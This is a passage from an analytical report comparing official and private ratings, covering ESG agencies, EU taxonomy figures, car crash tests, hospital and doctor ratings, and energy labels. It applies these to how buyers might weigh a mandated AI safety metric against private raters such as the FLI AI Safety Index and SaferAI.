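The experiment is a weak guide to how professionals would choose. Participants earned the same amount whatever they answered, and nobody asked them to defend a decision. A hospital purchasing officer can question the vendor, consult colleagues and find out how a test works. The officer might then give one measure much more weight than the other if it proved much more relevant to the hospital.

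Chrzan and Pott (2024) provide some evidence on professionals in *The steering effect of the EU taxonomy*, though only for the official metric. They studied 168 people who worked for banks, pension funds, insurers and similar organisations, and 152 people who invested their own money. Everyone saw a fictitious consumer goods company with good finances. One group saw only the financial figures, while a second also saw an ordinary environmental report. Three more groups saw all of this plus the company's taxonomy figures, which were average for its industry in one group, good in another and poor in the third.

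The professionals gave an investment recommendation on a five-point scale, from a clear "sell" to a clear "buy". Those who saw poor taxonomy figures rated the company 0.51 points lower than those who saw good ones. They also rated it 0.46 points lower than those who saw only financial figures, though the evidence for this gap is weaker (p = 0.064). Good figures made almost no difference compared with financial figures alone, so the professionals seem to have used the metric mainly as a warning.

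The private investors rated the company's attractiveness from 0 to 10. Those who saw poor taxonomy figures rated it 1.25 points higher than those who saw only its finances. Chrzan and Pott take this to mean that private investors reward taxonomy information regardless of what it shows. But the ordinary environmental report raised the rating by almost 1.2 points on its own. The poor taxonomy figures therefore added almost nothing, and a simpler explanation is that private investors ignored them.

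These groups had only 25 to 41 people each, and Chrzan and Pott excluded many others who hadn't noticed what information they were given. The study suggests that professionals would mark down a company for a bad official result, but no one saw a private rating, and they might mark a company down just as much for a bad one. If hospital buyers react mainly to bad results, A and B could both do worse than the tie in the online experiment implies, and a system with two middling scores could beat them.

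*Does the EU Taxonomy Regulation Nudge Investors?* studies professionals investing real money. It examines which mutual funds owned shares in 600 large European companies in 2021 and 2022, the first two years of taxonomy reporting. Funds committed to sustainability owned more of the companies with high green revenue, but less of those that earned a lot from activities on the EU's list and had poor carbon performance. This suggests that the funds checked the official figures against other evidence.

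These are associations, and the funds might have preferred the same companies before the figures came out. Funds that promote themselves as green must also disclose how much of their portfolio meets the taxonomy's criteria, so they have a reason to invest in companies with high green revenue even if they think a private rating is more informative. Similarly, a hospital that had to report its AI systems' official scores to a health ministry might choose System A even if it believed the auditor.

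## Why raters disagree and whether an official metric would settle it

The aluminium experiment showed participants at most one private rating per company. Real buyers may find several that disagree with each other as well as with the official result. Whether a mandated metric would settle the dispute depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose one auditor gives System A a 50 and another an 80. If one of them measured badly, a standard test could help show which. But if one judged how accurately the system summarises records and the other how well it resists hacking, both could be right, and an official score would add a third number without resolving the difference.

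Researchers have studied this question most closely for ESG ratings, because several agencies let them see the data behind the scores.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, give three reasons why two agencies rate the same company differently. The agencies may cover different subjects (scope). They may judge the same subject by different evidence (measurement). For example, one may assess labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases. Or they may disagree about how much each subject matters (weight).

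Here is an invented example with two raters and three indicators. Scores are in points above or below the industry average.

| | Rater 1: score | Rater 1: weight | Rater 2: score | Rater 2: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | +20 | 50% | +20 | 30% |
| Labour practices | +30 | 50% | −10 | 50% |
| Lobbying | Not covered | None | −20 | 20% |
| Overall rating | +25 | | −3 | |

The ratings are 28 points apart. Scope accounts for 4 of those points, because only Rater 2 looks at lobbying, which lowers its rating. To isolate measurement, we give both raters the same weights on the subjects they share, using the midpoints of their own weights, which are 40% for emissions and 50% for labour practices. They agree on emissions and differ by 40 points on labour practices, so at a 50% weight, measurement accounts for 20 points. The last 4 points come from weight, because Rater 1 gives more credit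 for the company's good emissions record.

If both raters adopted a standard measure of labour practices and the company scored +10 on it, the gap would fall from 28 points to 8. Agreeing on weights instead would reduce it only to 24.

Berg and colleagues did a similar calculation for 924 companies that six agencies all rated in 2014. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. On average across pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

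Making all the ESG agencies use the same weights would have done little to bring their ratings together, even though their priorities differ a lot. The three most important categories for one agency, KLD, were climate risk, product safety and pay, while those for Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. The hospital that reweighted three official tests to suit its own needs had a good reason to disagree with the government's average, but differences in weights are the smallest source of disagreement among ESG agencies.

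### How far apart the ratings are

The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Agreement was weaker still on social matters (0.42) and governance (0.30). Credit ratings, by comparison, have a correlation of about 0.99. If scores follow a normal distribution, we can convert these figures into the chance that two agencies put a random pair of companies in the same order:

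| | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ratings | 0 | 50% |
| ESG, least similar agencies | 0.38 | 62% |
| ESG, average | 0.54 | 68% |
| ESG, most similar agencies | 0.71 | 75% |
| Credit ratings | 0.99 | 95% |

An investor who wanted only companies that every agency rated highly would have had few to choose from. *Aggregate Confusion* (2020), an earlier draft by Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, reports that only 15 companies were in the top fifth of all six ratings, although each agency's top fifth contained about 184.

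Some of the disagreement concerns facts anyone could check. Whether the same person is both chair and chief executive is public record, yet the scores from the two agencies that rated it had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, one pair of agencies had negatively correlated scores, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", often called a halo effect, in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in the others too. After accounting for the company and the category, this effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. This may be because agencies assign analysts to companies rather than to subjects, so an analyst who admires a company may judge everything it does more kindly. Five good marks from one agency are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because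 a single favourable impression may have influenced them all.

### How much of this is error

The 56% attributed to measurement divergence includes some differences of opinion as well as error. Staff turnover and court cases are both evidence of how a company treats its workers, and a rating agency can sensibly prefer either. The 56% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the error that better measurement could remove.

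The percentages also depend on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap, and scope would have explained all of the disagreement. One agency, MSCI, also strongly affects the averages because it scores how exposed each company is to a problem as well as how well the company handles it. Without the five pairs that include MSCI, the averages are 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight. A different statistical method made scope as important as measurement. Weight mattered little in every version, and I would trust that result most.

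In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg and colleagues put the share of noise higher, at more than 60% of the total score. But they identify the signal in one agency's rating by what it shares with other agencies' ratings, so their method could count something real as noise if only one agency noticed it.

### Standardising the data but not the ratings

Although measurement may be the main problem, Berg and colleagues want to standardize only the data that companies disclose, not the ratings. They argue that a standard rating would lock in an imperfect measure and ignore differences in people's values.

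A single ranking may not represent what people want, as an old puzzle about voting shows. Suppose three hospitals compare Systems A, B and C. The first prefers them in the order A, B, C, the second in the order B, C, A, and the third in the order C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever system the government ranked first, a majority would prefer another one.

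This is a good argument against an official ranking presented as right for all buyers, but a much weaker one against an official measure of a single property. The three hospitals could disagree about how much invented drug doses matter compared with privacy and still agree that fewer invented doses are better.

Berg and colleagues' example of carbon accounting shows that standard data can also mislead. A small town gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant that cannot produce any more. A technology company opens a data centre nearby and buys the plant's entire output, so the town has to buy electricity from a coal plant. Under current accounting practice, the data centre reports no emissions, even though it caused the increase in coal power. Every agency could copy this zero into its rating, and they would all agree on a figure that leaves out the added coal emissions.

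A mandated metric can also be partly data and partly rating. Green revenue looks like company data, but it depends on the EU's judgement of which activities are green. A safety score of 80 would depend on a government's judgement of which failures matter and how much. The number of invented doses per 1,000 summaries would depend much less on such judgement. Berg and colleagues' argument therefore supports a law requiring developers to publish detailed results more than one that reduces those results to a grade.

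Berg (2025), in an article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. A borrower either repays or defaults, so credit agencies can learn from their mistakes. AI safety seems to lie between these cases. A hospital can count how many AI-written summaries are wrong, and raters could use that count to improve their predictions. They have no similar count for AI catastrophes, so they may keep disagreeing about that risk however much data they share.

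### Two ratings of the same AI companies

No study has yet broken down the disagreement between AI raters into differences in scope, measurement and weight, but two of the most detailed ratings of AI companies allow a rough attempt.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from current harms to readiness for much more capable AI. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

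In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI looked only at companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored 12 companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, which covered identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic again came first, with 34%, and the median score was 18%.

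Only five companies appear in both. The table also includes the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), whose evidence ended in November 2025, closer in time to the SaferAI scores.

| Company | SaferAI score | Index grade for frameworks, winter 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, summer 2026 | Index overall, winter 2025 | Index overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
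| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The two raters agree fairly well. They put nine of the ten possible pairs of companies in the same order if we use the Index's overall scores from summer 2026. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least that closely only about 4% of the time. The correlation is 0.87, well above the ESG average, but it is very imprecise because it is based on only five companies.

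Buyers will often find only one of these ratings for a company, though. The two ratings together cover 16 companies, but 11 appear in only one. A hospital choosing between Microsoft and Mistral, for example, couldn't use either rating to compare them.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI and the Index disagree on the order of only one pair, Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta ahead by one percentage point, while the Index put Google DeepMind clearly ahead in both editions.

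Stelling and colleagues attribute this to scope. They assessed only written commitments, whereas the Index also counts things like safety research and test results. But scope can't be the whole explanation, because the Index's winter 2025 grades for frameworks alone also disagreed with their ratings. The Index gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+, a full letter lower, which is about as large as the gap between their overall scores.

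Some of the remaining difference probably comes from what each rater measured. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not its quality. They warn that a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high. The Future of Life Institute made almost exactly this criticism of Meta, calling its framework relatively comprehensive but its trigger for action "set too high". Both raters could be right, since only the Institute judged whether Meta's threshold would work.

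Different weights could also have changed the order. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta for reducing risks (27% against 20%) and lower in the other three groups. If Stelling and colleagues had given risk reduction a third of the total weight instead of a quarter, and divided the rest equally, Google DeepMind would have finished very slightly ahead. Weight matters more here than the ESG figures would suggest because the two companies' overall scores were already close.

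By summer 2026, the Index's gap between the two frameworks had narrowed to a C against a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so some of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from rating at different dates. This also applies to Anthropic, since SaferAI scored its May 2025 policy and the summer Index graded a later version. The Index's reviewers criticised that version for weakening a commitment to pause development, yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-. The review panel had also changed slightly, which makes small changes in grade hard to interpret.

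Whether a company cooperates with the rater can also affect its grade. Meta overtook xAI between the winter and summer editions. xAI had answered the institute's survey only in winter, and Meta only in summer. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. Their grades also changed in other domains, so the survey explains at most part of the change in ranking. Although the Index is unsolicited, a company can still supply evidence that outsiders would otherwise lack.

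SaferAI has a closer link to one of the companies it scored. The paper discloses that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company, which came third with 24%. The researchers may have scored G42 leniently, or G42 may have known what a high-scoring framework should contain. The second possibility would also arise with an official metric, since every developer would know the criteria.

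### A halo around AI companies?

Companies that score well in one of the Index's domains tend to score well in the others. When the summer grades are converted to numbers on the institute's scale, the correlation between pairs of domains across the nine companies averages 0.86. The corresponding average for SaferAI's four groups of criteria is 0.60.

A rater effect would produce this pattern, but so could real differences between the companies. A company that invests in safety may well do better at everything, and the Index includes several companies that publish almost nothing, which pulls down their grades in most domains. Berg and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they had several agencies' scores for the same companies and subjects. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. If it published them, even without names, outsiders could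 test for a rater effect and see how much the reviewers disagree.

SaferAI's division of work may reduce the problem. One researcher scored three groups of criteria and another scored governance, each for all 12 companies, and two more then checked the scores for consistency. This is closer to assigning analysts by subject than by company, which should leave less room for one good impression of a company to affect all its scores.

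The Index's current harms domain, which includes safety benchmark results, correlates least with the other domains. Its correlation with the other five averages 0.72, while those five average 0.92 with each other. Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment, while Meta got a D- for current harms and a C- for its safety framework.

### Whether benchmarks would agree

A government that wanted to avoid these judgements could base its metric on a benchmark, since a fixed set of questions has no favourite companies. But it would have to choose which one. The Future of Life Institute uses four groups of tests, and their scope differs:

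- HELM Safety tests robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour.
- AIR-Bench follows the risks that government regulations and company policies name.
- TrustLLM covers trustworthiness more broadly, including ethics.
- The tests from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, include honesty under pressure and whether a model refuses when it should.

Even perfectly accurate tests could rank models differently. Suppose System A refuses 98% of dangerous requests but also 30% of harmless ones, while System B refuses 90% and 2%. A benchmark that contains only dangerous requests ranks A first. A benchmark that averages the share of dangerous requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered ranks B first, with 94% to A's 84%. Adding more questions would make each score more precise, but the two benchmarks would still rank the systems differently.

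According to the Index's reviewers, Anthropic and OpenAI did best on the benchmarks, while Mistral and DeepSeek were well behind. This helps a buyer tell the best from the worst, but a hospital is more likely to be choosing between models with similar scores, and small differences between tests can change their order.

Even if the benchmarks agreed, they might not measure safety in use, because they could all leave out the same harms. The reviewers noted that deployed products cause serious harms despite strong scores, and one described passing the tests as "basic functionality". Families have sued OpenAI, for example, alleging that its chatbot contributed to suicides. The institute treats benchmark results as a minimum because they leave out harms such as self-harm and delusions that develop in conversation with a chatbot.

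Counting real incidents would avoid that gap, but a company with ten times as many users will tend to have more incidents even if its model is equally safe. An official metric might help here. Private raters can't force companies to report incidents or usage, but a government could, and buyers could then compare incident rates.

### What an official metric would change

An official metric would probably help most by giving raters the same data to work from. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. If a government tested every model in the same way and published detailed results, raters would have less reason to disagree about facts and would no longer depend on whether a company had answered a survey.

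But raters can use the same inputs and still reach different conclusions. The Index already grades frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and refers to the evidence SaferAI collected, though its own panel does the scoring. The two raters still drew different conclusions about Meta and Google DeepMind. In the 2020 draft on ESG ratings, correlations between agencies rose when the researchers applied the same scope and weights to all of them, but differences in measurement remained.

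The official metric would also have its own scope. A government test could accurately measure whether models help people build weapons but provide almost no information about whether they invent drug doses, so a good result would not contradict an auditor's score of 50 for accuracy.

If raters use the official result, their agreement with it also becomes weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor bases half its rating on the official score. Its own tests still give A 50 and B 80, while the official scores are 80 and 50, so it publishes a rating of 65 for both. The gap between its ratings and the official scores has halved, although nobody has learned anything about either system.

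A hospital that didn't know about the change would count the official test twice. With the same weights as before, four fifths for the official score and one fifth for the rating, its estimate would rise from 74 to 77 for A and fall from 56 to 53 for B, widening A's lead from 18 points to 24. If the auditor publishes its formula, the hospital can recover the auditor's original scores, 50 for A and 80 for B, by doubling the 65 and subtracting the official score. Without the formula, it cannot tell whether the auditor has confirmed the official result or partly copied it.

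## What buyers do when cars, hospitals and appliances carry several ratings

In some markets, buyers already have official and private ratings of the same product. US car buyers can compare crash-test ratings from the government and from insurers, and US patients can look up a hospital in at least four rating systems. Researchers have measured how car sales and patient numbers respond to several of these ratings. Most studied one rating at a time, so their results can show that buyers respond to a rating, but not which rating they would follow if two disagreed.

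### Two ways to crash a car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, gives new cars one to five stars. NHTSA crashes each car into a fixed barrier at 35 mph, hits it from the side with a 3,015-pound sled, pulls it sideways into a pole, and measures how easily it tips over. The overall score combines the injury risks from these tests and gives more weight to the types of crash that cause more injuries on real roads.

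The stars are close to a mandated metric, because carmakers must show them on the window sticker whether they are good or bad. The agency also runs the tests itself, so carmakers cannot choose a lenient tester. But the ratings don't fully cover every car. Duong and Scott (2025) report in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* that the agency chose only 37 models to test for the 2025 model year, mostly ones it expected to sell well or that had changed a lot. Other cars may keep an older rating, and the label shows "Not Rated" for any type of crash the agency hasn't tested.

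The private rater is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that three insurance associations founded in 1959. It publishes bad results as well as good ones, and gives the best cars a Top Safety Pick award. Carmakers don't have to display its results, but winners often advertise the award. Insurers fund the institute and pay claims after crashes, so it has less reason to inflate its ratings than a rater that depends on carmakers' fees.

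The two programmes test different things. Wiesenfelder (2010), in *NHTSA Revamps Five-Star Safety Ratings*, described the main differences at the time:

| Danger | Government test | Insurers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal crash | The whole front of the car hits a solid wall | Half of the front hits a barrier that gives way, like another car |
| Side crash | A sled about the size of a midsize car, and a pole | A sled about the size of a full-size pickup truck, and no pole |
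| Rollover | How likely the car is to roll over | How well the roof protects people if it does |

A car that seldom rolls over but has a weak roof could do well on the government's rollover test and badly on the insurers'. Both organisations have said they consider their work complementary.

Neither programme tells buyers how much a car's weight protects them, though someone choosing between a small car and a large SUV would want to know. NHTSA warns that its overall scores are comparable only between cars of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other. Duong and Scott estimate that, in a collision between two cars, an extra 1,000 pounds in the other car raises the risk of a death by about 31% of the average risk.

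But Duong and Scott think society is better off when the ratings leave weight out. A heavy car protects its own passengers but endangers other road users, so ratings that rewarded weight would encourage buyers to get heavier cars as other people's cars grew heavier. They estimate that the additional deaths among other road users would cost about $213 million a year. A government may therefore have good reason to publish a metric that ignores something buyers care about, which gives private raters an opportunity to measure what the government leaves out.

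### When most cars score well

In Duong and Scott's data, the vast majority of the government's ratings are four or five stars, so they do little to distinguish one popular car from another. Duong and Scott suggest that so many ratings are high partly because of which models the agency chooses to test.

The government had already made its tests harder in 2010. It added the pole test, used a wider range of crash-test dummies and began to count head injuries from side crashes in the star rating. Before then, testers had recorded the forces on the dummy's head but left them out of the stars, so a buyer who looked only at the stars could miss a serious danger. Even now, if a door opens or fuel leaks during a test, the agency puts a warning symbol next to the rating but doesn't lower the overall score.

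The insurers' institute has raised its standards more often. For the 2015 model year, a car could win Top Safety Pick without any technology to prevent frontal crashes. It needed at least a basic system in 2016 and an advanced one in 2017. The institute added a headlight requirement in 2018 and a passenger-side crash test in 2019. An unchanged model could therefore lose its award.

Only 46% of the cars sold in Duong and Scott's sample had the award, so many cars with four or five stars probably lacked it. They don't report how often the two programmes disagreed, but this was probably the most common disagreement. It is a mild one, since a car can miss the award because of its headlights alone. The award helps buyers choose among cars that the stars no longer distinguish, and an auditor could do the same for AI systems if the official test became too easy.

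### What each rating does for car sales

Cars that win safety awards may sell well for other reasons, such as better engineering. In a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Duong and Scott account for this by using yearly changes in the award's rules. A car with a basic crash-prevention system could win in 2016, but a basic system wasn't enough in 2017. Comparing cars with the same test results under different rules lets them separate the effect of the award from that of measured safety.

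New-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 suggest that the award raised a model's sales by about 11%, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 22%. An average model had 0.6% of the market, so an 11% increase would bring its share to almost 0.67%. The estimate includes the effect of advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote the award.

Duong and Scott run a similar analysis of the government's fifth star, but the text and table in their appendix don't match. In the text, the estimated increase in sales is 8% to 9%, and none of the estimates is statistically significant. In the table, the increase is 12% to 14%, and two of the three estimates are significant at the 5% level. Both ranges are close to the effect of the private award. The estimates are so imprecise that the two ratings' effects would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before we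 could be confident of a real difference.

The similarity also doesn't show what buyers do when the two ratings disagree, because the analysis of each rating leaves out the other. Buyers who see five stars and no award might follow the government, follow the insurers or choose another car, and the estimates are compatible with all three.

Brumbelow's *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages* provides some evidence on what happens when a car loses the private award. Five weeks after the institute announced its 2016 awards, the pages for models that had lost theirs had 16% fewer views than in the week before the announcement. They still averaged more views than pages for models that had won in neither year. Brumbelow, who works for the institute, notes that page views aren't purchases. Some visitors may have been looking up a car they already owned.

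Buyers who follow the award probably get a safer car, but it is hard to say how much safer. Duong and Scott estimate it cuts the chance of a death in a two-car collision by 0.18 percentage points. The average chance was only 0.11%, so the real reduction must be smaller.

### Hospitals that are best on one list only

In the market for hospital care, hospitals are the sellers, and the buyers are patients, insurers and employers. These are the main ratings:

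| Rating | Who produces it | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall star rating | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public insurance for older people | Deaths, readmissions, safety, patients' experience and other measures |
| Leapfrog grade, A to F | A non-profit founded by employers | Safety |
| Healthgrades | A private company | Deaths and complications, by condition or operation |
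| U.S. News rankings | A media company | Specialist care for complex conditions |

CMS publishes the stars on its website, so hospitals cannot hide a bad result even if they leave it out of their advertising. Leapfrog's survey is voluntary, but it also grades hospitals that don't answer. To encourage more complete answers, Leapfrog introduced a badge in 2026 for facilities that fill in every section, according to Medical Economics (2026). Leapfrog is an example of large buyers creating their own rater, because it was created by employers, who pay for much of Americans' health care.

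Rau (2016) reported that hospitals had lobbied the Obama administration and Congress to block the official rating, arguing that it would make hospitals with the hardest cases look bad. CMS published it anyway in July 2016 and rated 3,617 hospitals. Only 102 got five stars, and few of those were among the hospitals that private raters considered the best in the country.

Badr and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement between Leapfrog's and the government's ratings in a study of 2,384 hospitals, using ratings they collected between February and October 2023. They treated an A from Leapfrog as equal to five stars, a B as four, and so on. On this scale, the two ratings differed by at least one star for 70% of hospitals and by at least two for 25%. AHRQ PSNet, a federal website on patient safety, summarises the study in *Hospital rating organizations' quality and patient safety scores* (2024).

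The 70% makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because Leapfrog is more generous. It gave an A to 29% of the hospitals, while the government gave five stars to only 14%. Many grades would therefore differ even if both put every hospital in the same order. We can use the number of hospitals at each grade to calculate how much disagreement to expect in the two extreme cases:

| | Differ by at least one step | Differ by at least two steps |
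|---|---|---|
| If both put the hospitals in the same order | 57% | 1% |
| What Badr and colleagues found | 70% | 25% |
| If the two ratings were unrelated | 76% | 35% |

The larger differences are harder to explain by generous scoring. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.37, about the same as for the two ESG agencies whose ratings were least similar. So a patient who switched from one rating to the other would often choose a different hospital.

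Private raters also disagree with each other, even about a single operation. Healthgrades and U.S. News gave different ratings for hip fracture treatment 61% of the time. Raters sometimes disagree on simple facts too. Leapfrog listed 198 hospitals where surgeons had left an object inside a patient, and Healthgrades listed 444, but only 164 hospitals were on both lists. The raters may have looked at different years, which would explain part of the gap.

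Austin and colleagues (2015) compared four private systems: Leapfrog, Healthgrades, U.S. News and the magazine Consumer Reports. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 844 hospitals were high performers in at least one system. Of these, 85 were high performers in two systems, 3 were in three, and none were in all four. But the Healthgrades list had only 100 places, so most of the 844 could not have appeared on it. Direct contradictions were much rarer, with HealthExec mentioning 27 cases in which a top performer in one system was a low performer in another.

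In WUSF's *What's A Patient To Do When Hospital Ratings Disagree?* (2015), Ben Harder of U.S. News said that raters don't have to agree on the best hospitals, as long as each measures what it set out to measure. This is a fair defence of specialist ratings but is less convincing for overall ratings, because patients may reasonably expect the "best" hospital to be good at the operation they need.

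### An official average that may not fit the patient

The government's stars have the same problem. *Properties of the Overall Hospital Star Ratings and Consumer Choice* (Hu and Nerenz, 2021) found that hospitals were seldom good or bad at everything. On a typical measure, 16% of five-star hospitals were in the bottom quarter, and 12% of one-star hospitals were in the top quarter. Hu and Nerenz also compared the stars with 45 measures from California and New York that the stars don't include, such as deaths after particular operations, and found a significant relationship for only four after allowing for the number of comparisons. They both work for a health system whose hospitals CMS rates, which gives them some reason to be critical, but their data are public.

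The stars also depend on technical choices that CMS could reasonably have made differently. In *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, Barclay and colleagues tried several alternatives and found that, on average, about half of hospitals would get a different number of stars. So the stars and a private rating sometimes conflict because of a technical decision at CMS rather than anything about the hospital.

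Hu and Nerenz think the stars may be more useful to organisations than to patients. An insurer deciding which hospitals to include in its network cares about all their departments and needs some basis for a yes-or-no decision on each hospital. A national purchasing agency that buys one AI system for many purposes is in a similar position. An overall safety score might suit the agency quite well, even if it is a poor guide for a hospital that only wants to summarise patient records.

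### Whether patients follow the ratings

Patients respond to private ratings. Pope (2012) found that changes in U.S. News rank shifted the average hospital's non-emergency Medicare patient numbers by about 5% a year. The non-emergency figure is the relevant one because people in an emergency have little chance to compare hospitals.

In *Online Reviews and Hospital Choice*, Sanbower (2022) found that some patients in Florida would travel further to a hospital with a higher rating on Yelp, a website where customers review businesses. Yelp rounds each hospital's average to the nearest half star, so averages of 3.24 and 3.26 appear as 3 and 3.5 stars. Sanbower used these jumps to separate the effect of the displayed rating from that of the hospital's quality. An increase of about half a star made patients willing to travel 8% further to give birth and 34% further for orthopaedic surgery. The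 ratings had no such effect on emergency patients.

The federal stars were available for only part of the study period, 2012 to 2017, partly because the industry objected to them, so the finding doesn't show that patients preferred Yelp to the government. A mandated AI metric could face similar interruptions if developers lobbied against it, and buyers would then get used to relying on something else.

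The evidence for the government's hospital data is weaker. *Hospital Compare and Hospital Choice* studied hip-replacement patients in Texas and found a modest but "not inconsequential" correlation between their choice of hospital and the results on the federal website.

Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch (2023), in *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?*, asked 1,025 people to choose between imaginary hospitals with separate federal-style stars for different aspects of quality. On average, respondents would pay $1,698 more for an extra star for clinical outcomes, but only $615 more for one for safety. For clinical outcomes, each step up to four stars was worth about $1,800, while the step from four to five was worth about $300. People were mostly trying to avoid bad hospitals, much as the professional investors in Chrzan and Pott's study used taxonomy figures as a warning.

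Trenaman and colleagues point to the same pattern in real choices of hospital for heart surgery in New York, where poor scores on public report cards reduced demand but good scores had no comparable effect.

Insurers resemble a hospital buying software more than patients do, because they employ people to negotiate with sellers. Dor, Encinosa and Carey (2016), in *Do Good Reports Mean Higher Prices?*, studied what large private insurers paid for heart procedures. Publishing federal ratings of hospitals tended to lower prices, but hospitals in the highest category largely avoided this. So an official rating may affect the price even when the buyer doesn't switch sellers. The study didn't test whether a conflicting private rating would have changed the result.

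### Choosing between doctors with conflicting ratings

The closest test of a conflict between official and private ratings comes from an experiment about family doctors. In *How Online Quality Ratings Influence Patients' Choice of Medical Providers*, Yaraghi, Wang and colleagues (2018) asked 949 Americans to imagine they had moved to a new town and needed a doctor. Each participant chose between two doctors eight times. Every doctor had a government rating and a commercial website rating for clinical care, and another of each for the patient's experience, such as how staff treated people. Each of the four ratings was either two or four stars.

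One of the eight pairs was a pure conflict case. One doctor had four stars from the government and two from the commercial websites for both clinical care and experience, and the other doctor had the reverse. Yaraghi and colleagues don't report how many people chose each doctor in this pair, but their statistical model gives the strength of each rating. We can use it to predict how people would choose between two doctors who differ only in the ratings listed:

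| Ratings that conflict | Predicted share choosing the doctor the government rates higher |
|---|---|
| Clinical care only | 55% |
| Patient experience only | 43% |
| Both | 48% |
| Both, among people with high trust in government | 56% |
| Both, among people with low trust in government | 39% |

High and low trust here mean one standard deviation above and below the average. Overall, the result is almost a tie, as it was in the aluminium experiment when both measures were visible, but people preferred the government's ratings for clinical care and the commercial websites' ratings for patient experience.

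Participants may have preferred the government's clinical rating because of the data behind it, not because it came from the government. They learned that it was based on official statistics on whether doctors followed practices that research supports, while the commercial clinical rating was based on patients' opinions of the doctor's medical expertise. Most people would probably trust the statistics more even if a private company had produced them. The experience ratings are a better comparison because both came from patients, though one used a national survey and the other used online reviews. Participants preferred the commercial experience rating, so government backing was not enough to make people prefer a rating.

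Trust in government made a larger difference than the overall result suggests. The predicted share following the government rises from 39% at low trust to 56% at high trust. This fits the finding by Nipper and colleagues that people who favoured regulation responded more strongly to green revenue. However, participants earned only 50 cents each, and the doctors were imaginary and differed only in their ratings.

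The studies of real purchases and hospital visits described above show that buyers respond to one rating, or to each of two ratings separately, but none isolates a conflict between an official and a private rating. Data for a direct test exist in some markets. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2021) linked hospital records of heart operations in Pennsylvania to the state's official report cards and to surgeons' ratings on Vitals, a private review website. Researchers could use records like these to study patients whose available surgeons had conflicting ratings.

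### A detailed number or a simple mark

In the fund experiment by Allcott and colleagues, investors responded to an official label only in its plainer format. Household appliances offer evidence from real purchases on the effect of presentation, because the US government backs both main energy labels. The compulsory yellow EnergyGuide label shows a refrigerator's estimated yearly electricity use and running cost. The voluntary Energy Star mark shows only that the model met a standard.

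A refrigerator with the Energy Star mark can use more electricity than one without it, because the standard depends on the refrigerator's size and type. A large certified model might use 600 kilowatt-hours a year, while a small uncertified one uses 400. A buyer who looks only for the mark would choose the one that costs more to run.

Houde (2018) studied US refrigerator purchases in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*. Some buyers were willing to pay far more for the Energy Star mark than the electricity savings were worth. Others considered electricity costs and ignored the mark, and a third group responded to neither. The first group seems to have relied on the mark instead of the more accurate electricity cost figure, even though sellers were required to display that figure.

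People chose nursing homes differently after the US government simplified its information about them. CMS had published many separate indicators for each home before it added a single rating of one to five stars. *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality* (Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) compared homes just above and just below the cut-offs between stars, which should be almost equally good. Homes that got the additional star had more new admissions six months later. Research cited by Yaraghi and colleagues found that one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the change, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

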